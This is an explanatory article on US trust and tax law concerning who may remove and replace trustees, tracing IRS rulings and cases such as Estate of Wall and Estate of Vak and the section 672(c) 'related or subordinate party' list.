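# Independence requirements for those who can remove and replace trustees

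## Trusts, trustees and the power to replace them

A trust is an arrangement in which one person, the trustee, holds property for the benefit of others. Independence requirements for those who can remove and replace trustees limit how closely connected the people in a trust may be. These rules come mainly from US tax law. They exist because a person who can dismiss a trustee and choose the next one may be able to decide what the trustee does without holding the office. The same problem can arise outside family trusts, since an auditor, a regulator or a board that checks an AI developer may also answer to somebody who can replace it.

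### The people in a trust

When a mother puts $10 million into a trust for her daughter and son, she is the settlor (called the "grantor" in US tax texts), the bank that holds and invests the money is the trustee, and the children are the beneficiaries. *Choice of Law in Trusts* (Scoles, 2002) gives the definition that American lawyers accept, which is that a trust is a "fiduciary relationship with respect to property" that arises because someone intended to create it. Whoever holds title to the property has duties to deal with it for others.

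The bank legally owns the $10 million, but as a fiduciary it must use the money for the children and not for itself, and they can sue if it fails them. It also owes them a duty of care. The traditional standard, quoted in *An Agency Costs Theory of Trust Law* (Sitkoff, 2004), is the care and skill of "a man of ordinary prudence" dealing with his own property.

The mother's trust is irrevocable, so she cannot take the money back or rewrite the terms on her own. Most American trusts are revocable. People use them as a substitute for a will, can cancel them whenever they like, and for tax purposes are still treated as owning the assets.

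Distributions from her trust are discretionary. The trust document fixes no shares, so the bank decides whether the daughter gets $200,000 to start a business, whether the son gets nothing this year, or whether both must wait. This discretion makes control of the trustee valuable. If the document required the bank to pay each child $50,000 every January, there would be little for anyone to influence.

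According to the legal scholar James Gordley, quoted by Scoles, a trust differs from an ordinary instruction to an agent because the settlor "can no longer exercise control over the trustee". A removal power, the power to dismiss a trustee and appoint a successor, is in some tension with that principle. The mother might keep the power herself, give it to the children, or give it to a protector, someone who is not the trustee but holds powers over the trust. Protectors are fairly new to American practice, and Stewart Sterk found that the law had not settled whether they owe enforceable duties to the beneficiaries or to anyone else.

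### Removal by a court and removal at will

If the trust document contains no removal power, children who want to remove the bank as trustee have to go to court and prove grounds. Utah Code's *Removal of trustee* section, in force in its present form since May 2025, follows the pattern of the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute that many states have adopted in some version. The settlor, a co-trustee or a beneficiary with a sufficiently direct interest may petition the court. The court may remove a trustee for a serious breach of trust, or because conflict among co-trustees substantially impairs the administration of the trust. It may also remove a trustee who is unfit, unwilling or persistently fails to run the trust effectively, if it finds that removal best serves the beneficiaries.

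Court petitions to remove a trustee are hard to win. *Removal of Trustees*, an ACTEC Foundation talk for practitioners by the Oklahoma lawyer Jim Milton, reviews the decisions. A technical error in administration is probably not enough. Hostility between trustee and beneficiary is usually not enough either, which is unsurprising because a trustee who follows the trust document will often have to refuse people money. In 2016, Wyoming's supreme court required an enhanced showing to remove a trustee whom the settlor herself had chosen. Milton thinks petitioners probably now need "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than the ordinary civil one, and he warns that a judge may refuse removal even if they provide it.

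Families tend to complain that the bank serving as trustee has merged with a larger one and the officer who knew the children has gone, that its fees are high, or that its returns are poor. None of these is a breach of trust, and states treat them differently. Iowa Code's *Removal of trustee* (2011) section lists all three as grounds for removal, though the fees must be excessive and the investment performance "consistently and substantially substandard". Missouri's version of the Uniform Trust Code, according to the law firm Sandberg Phoenix, lets beneficiaries ask a court to replace a competent trustee who charges too much.

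Pennsylvania's statute is stricter. It provides that a merger alone is not the "substantial change of circumstances" that would justify removal without fault. LexPlug's *In re McKinney* summarises a 2013 decision in which a court nonetheless removed a bank that had done nothing wrong, because a series of mergers had coincided with the beneficiaries' moving away. The judges asked whether the existing trustee or the proposed one would serve the family better. No-fault removal narrows the difference between removal with cause and removal without it, but the children must still hire a lawyer, file a petition and persuade a judge.

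Greenleaf Trust, a trust company, notes that a protector who can remove a trustee without cause need not give a reason or identify any facts. It contrasts this with Michigan's statute, where every ground for removal includes a word such as "serious", "substantial" or "persistent". According to a commentary on JD Supra, many trust documents give the settlor or the beneficiaries a power to remove the trustee, with or without cause.

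Settlors want such a clause partly for economic reasons. Beneficiaries who dislike a trustee cannot simply move the fund, as a bank's customer can move an account, and Sitkoff explains how American law entrenches the trustee against them. Under a rule from an 1889 Massachusetts case, *Claflin v. Claflin*, beneficiaries can end a trust early only if the settlor consents or if ending it would not frustrate a "material purpose" of the trust, and courts have readily found such a purpose. The rule protects the settlor's plan, but it also protects the trustee's job and a fee that is often a percentage of the fund. Sitkoff calls the resulting losses "agency costs", which arise when one person manages property whose gains and losses fall on another.

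A Pennsylvania case shows what can happen when a trust doesn't let beneficiaries replace the trustee. In 1928 Edward Winslow Taylor set up an irrevocable trust with the Colonial Trust Company as trustee. As Midpage recounts, mergers eventually turned Colonial into Wells Fargo, and the trust document gave the beneficiaries no express power to remove it. Three beneficiaries tried to amend the document to add that power, but the state supreme court refused in July 2017. Practitioners across the country noticed the decision, according to Hunton & Williams' *Court Rejects Effort at “Back Door” Trustee Removal by “Portability” Amendment* (2017). With the settlor dead, the beneficiaries could not simply agree to a clause letting them replace the bank without cause or court approval, and would have to prove statutory grounds for removal.

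A month after that ruling, Walter Garrison, the founder of CDI, signed an agreement with his son and grandchildren to add such a clause to three trusts he had created between 1967 and 1973. He died in February 2019. In April the family dismissed the trustees, who refused to leave, arguing that the new clause was invalid. The lower courts sided with the trustees. In January 2023, nearly four years after the dismissal, Justice Mundy (2023), writing for the state supreme court in *In re Trust under Deed of Walter R. Garrison*, held that a living settlor and all the beneficiaries can together make a change that the beneficiaries cannot make alone. A family may therefore still be able to add the clause to an existing trust if the settlor is alive and everyone agrees, but a mother drafting her trust today can get the same result by including a paragraph to that effect.

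The paragraph is also dangerous, because removal at will can be used against an honest trustee as well as a lazy or expensive one. The ABA's *Trustee Removal* (2018), a chapter in an American Bar Association guide for lawyers, advises against giving a removal power to spendthrift beneficiaries, because they will "shop around" for a corporate trustee they expect to be lenient and then appoint it. Even the threat of removal can influence a trustee. Suppose the bank in the example charges 1 percent a year, or $100,000. If the son can dismiss it tomorrow, the risk of losing that fee gives it a reason to hesitate before turning him down. The same holds if the power belongs to the mother, who gave the money away and may still have firm views on which child deserves it.

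### Three questions about independence

Lawyers and clients often say that a trust "needs someone independent". The phrase can mean at least three things:

- Is the sitting trustee independent?
- Must the replacement be independent?
- Must the person who holds the removal power be independent?

In the example, these questions concern the bank, whoever would succeed it, and whoever can dismiss it, and the answers can differ. The bank may have no tie to the family, yet if the mother can replace it with her brother, its independence lasts only as long as she is content with its decisions. If she can appoint only unconnected trust companies, she is still not independent, but the present trustee and any successor have no connection to her. A third arrangement gives the power to a family friend without restricting whom the friend may appoint, which leaves the mother's brother eligible again.

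Some clauses impose independence requirements on the successor trustee but none on the people who can remove a trustee. The clause that the Garrisons added let a majority of the adult income beneficiaries remove "with or without cause, any Independent Trustee" and either appoint another Independent Trustee or leave the office vacant. The beneficiaries who held this power were the people the trustees paid. Alper Law's *Sample Successor Trustee and Removal Clause* also lets a beneficiary remove the trustee and restricts only the choice of successor. The new trustee must be a bank or trust company, and no beneficiary may appoint himself or herself, another beneficiary, or anyone related to or employed by a beneficiary.

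A successor trustee's independence also has to be judged in relation to a particular person. If the mother holds the power, the successor's closeness to her matters for her taxes. If the daughter holds it, the successor's closeness to the daughter matters as well. The Internal Revenue Service addressed the first case in *Rev. Rul. 95-58* (1995), under which the successor must not be "related or subordinate" to the settlor, as defined by a list in section 672(c) of the tax code.

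### What turns on the answers

The most money is at stake under the federal estate tax, which applies to what a person owns at death and to some of what she has given away. Two sections of the tax code cover gifts over which the giver kept control. Section 2036 covers property that she transferred while keeping for life the right to decide who enjoys it or its income. Section 2038 covers property whose enjoyment she could still change at her death by altering, amending, revoking or terminating the arrangement. The IRS explains that the capacity in which she held such a power doesn't matter. If the mother had named herself trustee, with discretion over who gets what, the whole trust would count as part of her estate. The question for a removal power is whether being able to replace the bank puts her in the same position as if she were the trustee herself. Lawyers call treating her that way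 attribution.

Few families are rich enough to owe federal estate tax. The exemption (officially the "basic exclusion amount") is $15 million for people who die in 2026, up from $5.49 million in 2017, according to the table on the IRS's *One, Big, Beautiful Bill* page. *2027 tax brackets* (Almazora, 2026) reports that it rises to $15.48 million in 2027. According to Best Law Firms' *2026 Adjustments to Estate, Gift, Generation-Skipping Transfer Tax, and Income Tax Brackets*, the rate above the exemption is 40 percent, a married couple can shelter $30 million in 2026, and the present exemption level has no expiry date, though Congress can change it.

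The mother hopes to keep the growth of the $10 million trust out of her estate. Suppose she sets up the trust in 2026, keeps $5 million for herself, makes no other taxable gifts, and dies many years later, when the trust holds $25 million and, for simplicity, the exemption is still $15 million. If the trust is outside her estate, the calculation counts the $10 million she gave away, at its value when she gave it, and the $5 million she kept. The exemption covers both exactly, so no tax is due. But if a careless sentence about who may replace the bank leads to attribution and brings the trust into her estate, the calculation counts $25 million plus $5 million. That is $15 million over the exemption, and the resulting tax could leave the children with $6 million less.

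The gift tax raises the same issue during her life. Under the regulations to section 2511, a gift is incomplete to the extent that the giver keeps the power to name new beneficiaries or change the shares of existing ones, unless she holds that power as a fiduciary and it is limited by a fixed or ascertainable standard, such as paying for a child's education. An incomplete gift incurs no gift tax, but the property and its later growth remain in her taxable estate.

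Income tax follows different rules. If they treat the settlor as the owner of a trust, section 671 of the Internal Revenue Code adds the trust's income to her own, even if she receives none of it. Broadly, section 674 treats her as the owner if she, or someone with no stake of their own in the trust, can decide who benefits. Its exceptions include one for trustees who are sufficiently independent of her. The outcome depends mostly on who actually holds the discretion, so the identity of the current trustee matters in a way that it does not for the estate tax. Some settlors choose to be taxed as the owner, because paying the trust's tax themselves leaves more in the trust for their children.

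Creditors are the remaining worry, even for families with far less than $15 million. If the son's business fails, the Uniform Trust Code generally prevents his creditors from forcing the bank to make a discretionary payment, even if the bank has abused its discretion in refusing him. Courts can make an exception for child support and alimony. The protection depends on the bank, not the son, making the decision. If he can dismiss the bank at will and appoint a friend who will pay him on request, a creditor has grounds to argue that he effectively owns the money. If the mother has made herself one of the beneficiaries, her own creditors can in most states reach whatever the trustee could pay her, however independent the trustee is.

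## When a power to replace the trustee counts as the trustee's own power

Suppose the mother has left the decisions about payments to the bank but has kept the power to dismiss it and choose another. From 1979 to 1995 the IRS treated a settlor in that position as if she were the trustee, which brought the trust into her taxable estate. The argument for doing so runs like this:

1. The settlor can dismiss the trustee at any time, without giving a reason.
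2. A trustee that fears dismissal will do what she wants.
3. If it won't, she can replace it with one that will.
4. She therefore holds the trustee's powers, and the estate tax should treat her accordingly.

The argument's premises are about what the trust document permits and how trustees behave, but its conclusion is about what the tax code means by a "right" or a "power". So someone could believe that most banks would give in to the mother and still deny that she has a right to decide who gets the money.

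### A settlor who can appoint herself

If the trust document lets the mother dismiss the bank and become trustee herself, everyone agrees that she holds the bank's powers, because she can use them without needing a compliant trustee. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Transfers with retained life estate* (1958), which interprets section 2036, treats a settlor as having the trustee's powers if he is free to dismiss the trustee at any time and take the office himself. *Section 20.2038-1*, the matching regulation under section 2038, contains the same rule but makes an exception for a settlor who could take the office only under limited conditions that did not exist when he died.

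A power to replace the trustee can count even if the settlor never used it. *Clark v. United States* (1960) describes the case of a Mrs. Fabbri, who could have replaced a trustee named Irwin with herself under New York law. As trustee, she could have joined with a man named Morris to end the trust. A federal court treated her as if she had replaced Irwin, which brought the trust under section 2038.

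A person who gives property to a trust can keep control over who benefits from it without being a trustee. The American College of Trust and Estate Counsel (ACTEC, 2008) describes *Rifkind v. United States* (1984), in which a man gave property to a charitable trust that paid its income to a foundation he had created. He was not a trustee, but until two years before his death he was one of the foundation's three directors and helped choose which charities got the money. The court found that he had kept the right to decide who enjoyed the income.

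Mrs. Fabbri and the foundation's director could both have lawfully taken part in the decisions without anyone simply doing what they wanted. Neither estate tax regulation covers a settlor who may appoint anyone except herself as trustee.

### How the IRS came to treat the settlor as trustee

The fullest statement of the argument for attribution comes from an income tax case. Warren Corning set up a family trust in 1929 and kept the right to substitute "another and different Trustee" at any time. After his father died in January 1946, the trustee, the City Bank Farmers Trust Company, could amend or revoke the trust and divide the income among Corning's wife and descendants as it saw fit, but it could pay nothing to Corning. The tax authorities treated the trust's income for 1946 to 1950 as his.

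Judge Rice upheld the tax in *Corning v. Commissioner* (1955). He thought that a trustee whom the settlor could dismiss without cause "would probably accede to the grantor's wishes", and that if it did not, Corning would probably find one that would. He expected even a large trust company to give in on how to divide money among a settlor's children, because the settlor knows them better and the company has no expertise in such decisions comparable to its expertise in investing. A bank may resist a settlor who wants to pick the stocks, because it has its own investment policies.

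Rice dealt with an awkward precedent, *Central National Bank v. Commissioner*, in the same way. The settlor in that case could replace the trustee of three trusts with any other trust company in Cleveland, but an appeals court declined to tax him on their income. The dispute there was about control of investments.

Rice's distinction is plausible, but he had no evidence that trustees behave as he predicted. The parties had agreed all the facts beforehand, and he declined to ask whether Corning had ever influenced the trustee because he thought the existence of the power settled the matter. Corning's clause was also very loose. Corning argued that the clause allowed only a company as successor, since it referred to the successor as "it". Rice replied that Corning could then appoint a company he owned outright, or choose an independent one "after first ascertaining that such trustee would follow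 his directions".

In 1960 Judge Forrester of the Tax Court used similar reasoning in an estate tax case. Arthur Klauber had served as a trustee of his own trust with his brother and a bank, and he could force either of them to resign. With the written approval of the individual trustees, the trust could pay up to $4,000 of principal a year to its current income beneficiary, who was Klauber's wife during his life. His executors argued that a New York court could have blocked a dismissal unless it approved the successor. Forrester disagreed, finding that when the trust document gives an unlimited removal power, a court has no control over the dismissal and will reject a successor only if the appointment would clearly harm the beneficiaries. He held that Klauber could have appointed someone he dominated, and so had the power over those payments himself. The IRS wanted to include the whole trust,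 worth $353,324, in the estate, but Forrester included only $31,280, the value of the right to the annual payments.

Forrester contrasted Klauber with the settlor in an earlier case, *Commissioner v. Irving Trust Co.*, whose "friendly" bank had paid him money from the trust whenever he asked. The bank's power was not attributed to that settlor, and the trust stayed out of his estate, because he had no legal means of making the bank pay. In *Corning*, a removal power had led to attribution without any proof that the trustee obeyed the settlor.

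The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 79-353* (1979) applied the argument to the estate tax generally. A revenue ruling is a published statement of how the IRS applies the law to particular facts. The facts here were close to the mother's. A settlor, D, created an irrevocable trust in 1972, and a corporate trustee could pay D's adult children as much as it thought proper. D could not become trustee but could replace the trustee without cause, provided the successor was also a company. D died in 1977 with the original trustee still in office. The IRS held that the whole trust belonged in D's estate.

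Most of the ruling's reasoning concerned settlors who could appoint themselves as trustee. It then used the word "Thus" to move to settlors who could appoint only others. It quoted *Corning* in support, along with a 1958 appeal decision, *Van Beuren v. McLoughlin*, which had called the power to replace a trustee "extremely potent" even for a settlor who could not become trustee.

The IRS attributed a trustee's powers to the settlor only if the settlor could dismiss the trustee at will. *Rev. Rul. 77-182* (1977) considered a settlor who could name a new corporate trustee only if the old one resigned or a court removed it. The IRS did not attribute the trustee's powers to him. A settlor who must wait for a vacancy cannot pressure the trustee by threatening to dismiss it.

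Practitioners disliked the 1979 ruling. It caused "considerable consternation", according to *Donor power remove trustee approved*, and *Trustee Removal Powers*, a 1991 article for lawyers, reported that it had been widely criticized. By then the IRS had also used a private letter ruling to extend the idea from settlors to beneficiaries who could replace the trustee.

Revenue Ruling 81-51 had earlier given some relief. As the IRS later summarised it, the 1979 ruling would not apply to transfers made before its publication on October 29, 1979, if the trust was already irrevocable on October 28. This would have exempted D, whose 1972 trust was the IRS's own example, but not anyone who made a transfer after the publication date.

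### *Estate of Wall*

Helen Wall of Wisconsin created three irrevocable trusts on December 19, 1979, about seven weeks after the cut-off, one for her daughter, Kathryn Barth, and one for each of her granddaughters, Sarah Ann and Amy Elizabeth. The trustee of all three was First Wisconsin Trust Company, a large firm in which Wall had no significant stake. It had complete discretion over payments to Kathryn. For each granddaughter, it had discretion over income until she was 21 and over principal until she was 30.

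Kathryn's trust allowed either Wall or Kathryn to dismiss the trustee by written notice. Any successor had to be a company qualified to run trusts in the United States and "completely independent from the Grantor". The granddaughters' trusts gave this power to Wall alone. They required the successor to be an independent trust company and barred Wall and any firm in which she had an interest from serving.

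Wall never tried to replace First Wisconsin. After she died in October 1987, her estate left the trusts' assets off its tax return, and the IRS demanded another $44,948.

Judge Nims of the Tax Court ruled for the estate in 1993. He began with the authorities behind the 1979 ruling. He accepted the ruling for settlors who could appoint themselves, but called its extension to other successors a "quantum leap". The settlor in *Van Beuren* could have appointed herself, so the remark about a potent power had not decided that case. *Corning* was an income tax case under law that Congress had since replaced, and a later regulation cast doubt on it. Since no precedent settled the question, Nims gave two reasons of his own for his decision.

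The U.S. Supreme Court defined the word "right" in section 2036 in *United States v. Byrum* (1972). Milliken Byrum had put shares in three companies he controlled into a trust for his children, with an independent bank as trustee. He kept the right to vote the shares, to veto their sale and to replace the bank with another corporate trustee. The government argued that he controlled the companies' dividends, and therefore how much income reached the trust and who enjoyed it.

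The justices disagreed by six votes to three. They held that a "right" means "an ascertainable and legally enforceable power". Byrum could elect the companies' directors but could not order them to pay a dividend, because they owed duties to all the shareholders. He also could not make the bank pay the children whatever income the trust received.

Nims applied the definition to Wall. She had an enforceable right to dismiss First Wisconsin, but none to tell it how much to pay Kathryn. He thought the IRS was speculating when it claimed that she could have controlled the payments by threatening to replace First Wisconsin.

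*Byrum* is good authority for the definition but weak authority on removal powers, because the U.S. Supreme Court gave Byrum's removal power little attention. The Court did remark that he would have been "imprudent" to dismiss the bank for complaining about his conduct, since the next trustee would inherit the complaint. This is a reason to doubt that a settlor can escape a difficult trustee by replacing it, but only where there is a legal claim to pass on. If the mother dismisses her bank for refusing the son $200,000, its successor inherits no claim against her and can consider the request afresh.

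The definition also fits section 2038 less neatly, because that section uses the word "power", not "right". Nims was willing to assume that Wall's removal power was a power to "alter, amend, revoke, or terminate". But he held, for the same reasons he had given under section 2036, that it still could not affect anyone's enjoyment of the property.

His other reason was that First Wisconsin owed its loyalty to the beneficiaries. It would have breached its duty by making a payment because Wall wanted it, or by agreeing with her before its appointment how it would use its discretion. Nims refused to infer a "fraudulent side agreement" without evidence of one. He also saw innocent reasons for keeping a removal power, such as a beneficiary moving far away or the bank merging with one from another state.

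But a trustee's duty does not guarantee that it will resist pressure. The friendly bank in *Irving Trust* gave its settlor what he asked for. Nims himself pointed out that only the beneficiaries, not the settlor, can sue a trustee for breach. In the mother's trust, a daughter who receives more because her mother pressured the bank has little reason to complain, and a son who receives less may never find out why.

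A settlor who acts as her own trustee owes the beneficiaries the same duties as a bank, yet the trust still counts as part of her estate. The duty alone therefore cannot explain why Wall's trusts stayed out of her estate. The difference is that a settlor-trustee may lawfully make the decisions herself, whereas First Wisconsin would have had to break the law to let Wall make them. This is a good account of what Wall had a right to do, but a weaker prediction of what a bank that wants to keep its fees would do. Nims, like Rice, was also working from facts that the parties had agreed.

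Lawyers kept arguing about how much fiduciary duties should count under *Byrum*. ACTEC's *Amicus brief in Strangi v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2004) concerned control over payments from a family partnership. In it, ACTEC urged the Supreme Court to ask whether state-law duties were enough to keep such control from amounting to a "right".

### *Estate of Vak*

The year before *Wall*, a federal appeals court rejected the IRS's argument on narrower grounds. On January 2, 1981, Joseph A. Vak put 2,757 shares of Joe Vak Farms into an irrevocable trust. The trustees were his son, Joseph R., and his daughter-in-law, Julie. Vak could dismiss them with or without cause, but he could not appoint anyone related or subordinate to him under section 672(c).

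The trust divided its beneficial ownership into 100 equal certificates, all of which Vak held at first. On the day he created the trust, he gave 50 to his three grandchildren, to hold jointly with their father. A year later he gave another 23 to family members. The trustees could pay income or principal to any certificate holder, including Vak, in any proportion.

In February 1985 a Nebraska court approved changes that ended Vak's removal power and his eligibility for discretionary payments. His son, by then his legal guardian, gave away the remaining 27 certificates that November.

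*Estate of Joseph A. Vak v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (Hansen, 1992) concerned when Vak had completed his gift. The IRS argued that because he could change the trustees, he could have directed the trust's assets back to himself until he lost that power in 1985. The Tax Court agreed that the whole gift became complete in February of that year. The Eighth Circuit reversed the decision. Writing for the court, Hansen said the IRS overstated its position when it claimed that Vak could install people "who would do his bidding", since he could choose only independent successors.

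The removal power did not delay any of the gifts. He therefore dated them by the certificates: 50 on January 2, 1981, 23 on January 2, 1982, and 27 on November 1, 1985.

Hansen looked only at the people Vak could have appointed. The trustees in office were close family, and a son is on the section 672(c) list. The opinion does not discuss whether they might have obeyed Vak to keep their positions. Perhaps the threat of removal was weak, since Vak would have had to replace an obliging son with a stranger. A son may also obey his father without any threat, but the courts had not regarded family closeness as enough for attribution. In *Estate of Ballard*, which Forrester discussed, the Tax Court's predecessor refused to treat a wife's power to revoke a trust as her husband's. It found no sign that he controlled what she did.

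*Vak* and *Wall* therefore reject different parts of the IRS's argument. In *Vak*, Hansen reasoned that the restriction in the trust document kept Vak from finding a compliant replacement. In *Wall*, Nims denied that pressure on a trustee gives the settlor a legal right, and that reasoning does not obviously depend on who the successor is.

### What Revenue Ruling 95-58 holds

In August 1995 the IRS gave up its position, citing both decisions. It revoked the 1979 ruling and the 1981 ruling that had limited it. It also modified Revenue Ruling 77-182, which concerned the settlor who had to wait for a vacancy. Under the modified ruling, he "would not have retained a trustee's discretionary control over trust income" even if he could have removed the trustee and appointed an individual or company that was not related or subordinate to him under section 672(c).

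This is the entire new rule. It goes further than *Wall*, which concerned only corporate trustees, by also covering individuals. It sets no condition for the current trustee. The sentence refers to income, but the IRS also listed the ruling under section 2038 and the gift tax.

The IRS ruling simplifies the decision in *Vak*. It says the court held that the gift was complete when Vak created the trust and transferred the assets to it. But Hansen found "no merit" in the argument that putting the shares into the trust had completed the gift. Vak still held all the certificates then and could have kept them. Only the half he gave away that day was a completed gift. The simplification does not affect the point for which the IRS cited the case, that a restricted removal power does not make a gift incomplete, but it could mislead a settlor who keeps a beneficial interest.

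The IRS also paraphrased the estate tax regulations loosely, saying they apply to a settlor who can appoint "anyone (including the decedent)". The regulations mention only a settlor who can appoint himself. The IRS's wording makes it harder to see that the regulations leave out a settlor who can appoint anyone except himself.

### If the mother may appoint her brother

Suppose the trust document bars the mother from serving as trustee but lets her replace the bank with her brother, who is on the section 672(c) list. Revenue Ruling 95-58 does not protect her, but it is less clear that she owes the tax. If the ruling is a safe harbour, it protects only people who meet its condition, and her case falls under the general law. If it marks a boundary, anyone who fails the condition is treated as holding the trustee's powers, including her.

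The wording supports reading the ruling as a safe harbour, since it describes one kind of harmless power and doesn't address others. ACTEC used that term in its 2008 comments to the IRS. But the IRS has written at least once as if the ruling set the limit on which powers are harmless.

The IRS (2000) issued a private letter ruling to a couple whose lawyer had made a drafting error in their trust. The trust let the husband dismiss the trustees and appoint others, "one of whom" was neither himself nor a related or subordinate party. The lawyer had evidently meant "none of whom". Read literally, the clause might have let the husband appoint himself or a relative as one of the trustees. The IRS wrote that, on that reading, he would hold the trustees' powers and the trust would be in his estate. A county court corrected the wording retroactively to the day the couple signed the document, and the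 IRS accepted the correction.

The letter is only modest evidence about the brother. It binds the IRS only towards the couple who asked for it, and nobody may cite it as precedent. The IRS also considered the husband and his relatives together, and the husband's power to appoint himself would have been enough to produce the tax.

*Vak* gives the IRS a better argument, because Hansen ruled for the settlor on the ground that the settlor could not appoint people like the brother. Forrester's decision about Klauber also gives the IRS a better argument, though it came before *Byrum*.

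The regulations support the mother because they mention only a settlor who appoints himself. Both grounds in *Wall* also support her, since she could not legally compel her brother to pay the son, and he would breach his duty if he simply followed her orders. She could also cite *Estate of Beckwith*, a 1970 decision that Nims discussed. The settlor there could appoint anyone except himself and still won, although his trustees had to pay adult beneficiaries all the income, which left much less discretion to attribute to him.

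The mother seems to have the better argument under section 2036. But her executors would have to win in court, with perhaps $6 million at stake on the figures used earlier. She can avoid the dispute by giving up the right to appoint her brother.

The ruling treats the first trustee differently from a replacement. According to ACTEC, a relative can serve as the initial trustee without transfer tax risk, provided he is neither the settlor nor a beneficiary and has no legal duty to support a beneficiary. ACTEC's members advise families who benefit from this reading, but the facts of *Vak* are consistent with it. The mother could therefore name her brother as the initial trustee, but if she later dismissed him, reappointing him would fall outside the ruling.

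No later ruling or decision appears to have displaced Revenue Ruling 95-58. The IRS relied on it in *Private Letter Ruling 201702017* (2017), concluding that a beneficiary, a son with a restricted power to replace the trustee, did not have a "general power of appointment". That is broadly a power to take the property for oneself, and it would have brought the property into his own estate. Drafters still use the ruling's condition in other clauses. In a letter released in November 2025, the IRS described a trust that leaves decisions about discretionary payments to trustees who are not related or subordinate to anyone who contributed to it.

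### The income tax rule

For income tax, a regulation settles when a power to replace the trustee counts as the trustee's own power. The exception for independent trustees in section 674(c) applies only if the settlor is not a trustee and no more than half of the trustees are related or subordinate parties who are subservient to her wishes.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Limitations on exceptions in section 674(b), (c), and (d)*, a trust loses the exception if the settlor could use her power to change the trustees to create a set that fails the test. A power to replace an independent trustee with anyone, including herself, therefore disqualifies the trust, but a power to replace one only with another independent trustee does not. A power she can use only after an event such as a trustee's death, resignation or breach of duty also does not disqualify the trust, provided that event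 has not occurred during the tax year. Revenue Ruling 77-182 similarly treats a settlor who must wait for a vacancy for estate tax purposes.

Under this approach, the settlor may dismiss trustees as often as she likes, as long as every possible successor is independent. No one has to guess whether a bank would give in to a threat. In *Corning*, by contrast, Rice treated even an independent trust company as suspect because the settlor could dismiss it.

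The income tax rule can also be more generous about relatives than Revenue Ruling 95-58. Suppose the mother's trust must always have two trustees, one of them independent, and she may appoint her brother as the other. Even if he did whatever she asked, no more than half of the trustees would be subservient relatives, so her removal power would not disqualify the trust from the exception under section 674(c). For estate tax, the ruling would not cover her, because the same clause lets her appoint someone on the section 672(c) list.

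## Who is a "related or subordinate party"

Revenue Ruling 95-58 and the income tax exception for independent trustees both depend on the definition of a "related or subordinate party" in section 672(c) of the Internal Revenue Code. The term covers any "nonadverse party" who is:

- the settlor's spouse, if living with the settlor
- the settlor's father, mother, issue (descendants of any generation), brother or sister
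- an employee of the settlor
- a corporation in which the shareholdings of the settlor and the trust are "significant from the viewpoint of voting control", or any employee of that corporation
- a subordinate employee of a corporation in which the settlor is an executive

This is a status test, which depends on relationships and not on conduct. The mother's brother is on the list because he is her brother, whether or not they get along. Congress enacted the list in 1954. The official notes record one later amendment to the subsection, in 1996, which did not change who is on the list.

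### Going through the list

Even a close relative is not a "related or subordinate party" if he is an adverse party, because the definition covers only nonadverse parties. An adverse party is someone with a substantial beneficial interest in the trust that would be harmed if he used, or failed to use, a particular power. A person who would lose money by obeying the settlor has a reason to refuse. Under Internal Revenue Service regulations, an interest is substantial if its value is "not insignificant" compared with the value of the property that the power covers. A trustee's interest as trustee doesn't count, so a bank is not adverse merely because it wants to keep its fees.

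A person can be adverse for only part of a trust. Suppose four people share a trust's income equally, and the settlor can revoke the trust if one of them, A, consents. A has a reason to protect only his own quarter, so the regulations treat the settlor as the owner of the other three quarters. Whether someone is adverse also depends on the power involved. Someone who will receive the principal in ten years has a reason to oppose returning it to the settlor now, but may have no reason to oppose paying the settlor the income until then.

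A spouse is on the list only while living with the settlor, a condition the statute does not define. Moving out may make no difference for income tax, because section 672(e) treats the settlor as holding every power that belongs to someone who was her spouse when the power was created. Until Congress changed it in 1988, this rule also applied only to couples who lived together. It now makes an exception only for couples who had legally separated under a decree of divorce or separate maintenance. If the mother makes her husband a trustee and he later moves out, he is no longer on the list, but for income tax she is still treated as holding his powers. Section 672(e) does not apply to the estate tax.

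The list of family members omits grandparents, aunts, nieces, cousins, unmarried partners and everyone related to the settlor only by marriage, except the spouse. *Related Parties and the Need to Bridge the Gap* (Soled and Gans, 2011) describes how much such lists vary within the tax code. Section 267, which disallows losses on sales between relatives, counts all ancestors and expressly includes half-siblings. Section 318, a rule about who owns shares in a company, counts parents, children and grandchildren but not siblings.

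The line Congress drew in section 672(c) can look arbitrary. The 7th Circuit's *Edward M. Goemans v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (1960) concerned a man who had set up four trusts in 1944, one for each of his young children, with his wife, his two sisters and a brother-in-law each serving as trustee of one. The section's present list would cover the wife and the sisters but not the brother-in-law, though the father presumably trusted all four about equally.

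The rest of the list concerns work and business. It includes all of the settlor's own employees, even her housekeeper or personal assistant. If she and the trust together hold enough shares to matter in a company's votes, the list also covers the company and all its employees, including a chief executive who is nominally her superior.

Neither section 672(c) nor the Internal Revenue Service regulation sets a minimum shareholding. The test is based on votes, so a block well under half could be enough. By comparison, Soled and Gans note that section 267 requires more than 50 percent of a company's stock by value and section 318 requires 50 percent or more. The trust's shares are added to the settlor's, so if the mother kept 15 percent of a family company and put 20 percent into the trust, the relevant holding would be 35 percent.

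Her relatives' shares do not count, because the statute mentions only the holdings of the settlor and the trust. Read literally, it covers the mother's brother but not a trust company that he owns outright. A court might well reject that reading, and a careful drafter would bar such a company by name.

An executive's subordinates are on the list even if she owns no shares in the company. If the mother is finance director of a large public company, her deputy is on the list, but the chief executive is not. The statute does not specify whether "subordinate" means only someone who reports to her or anyone of lower rank, such as a junior engineer in another department whom she has never met.

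### Proving that a relative is not subservient

For some purposes, the law presumes that a person on the list is subservient to the settlor, meaning that he uses his powers as she wishes. The family can rebut this presumption by a "preponderance of the evidence", which means showing that he more likely than not makes up his own mind. For those purposes, the test therefore depends on how he actually makes decisions as well as on whether he is on the list.

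Under the income tax exception in section 674(c), the functional test of subservience applies only to people on the list. A brother is on the list, but he can pass the test if evidence shows that he is not subservient to the settlor. A friend who is not on the list is not tested, even if he does whatever the settlor asks.

Congress limited the presumption to three sections of the income tax rules. Section 674 concerns powers over who benefits from a trust, section 675 includes a rule about trusts that lend money to their settlors, and section 672(f) concerns foreign settlors. Under section 672(f), the presumption can work in a family's favour. A foreign settlor who can take back the property with a subservient relative's consent is treated like one who needs nobody's consent, and so stays within an exception to the section's restrictions.

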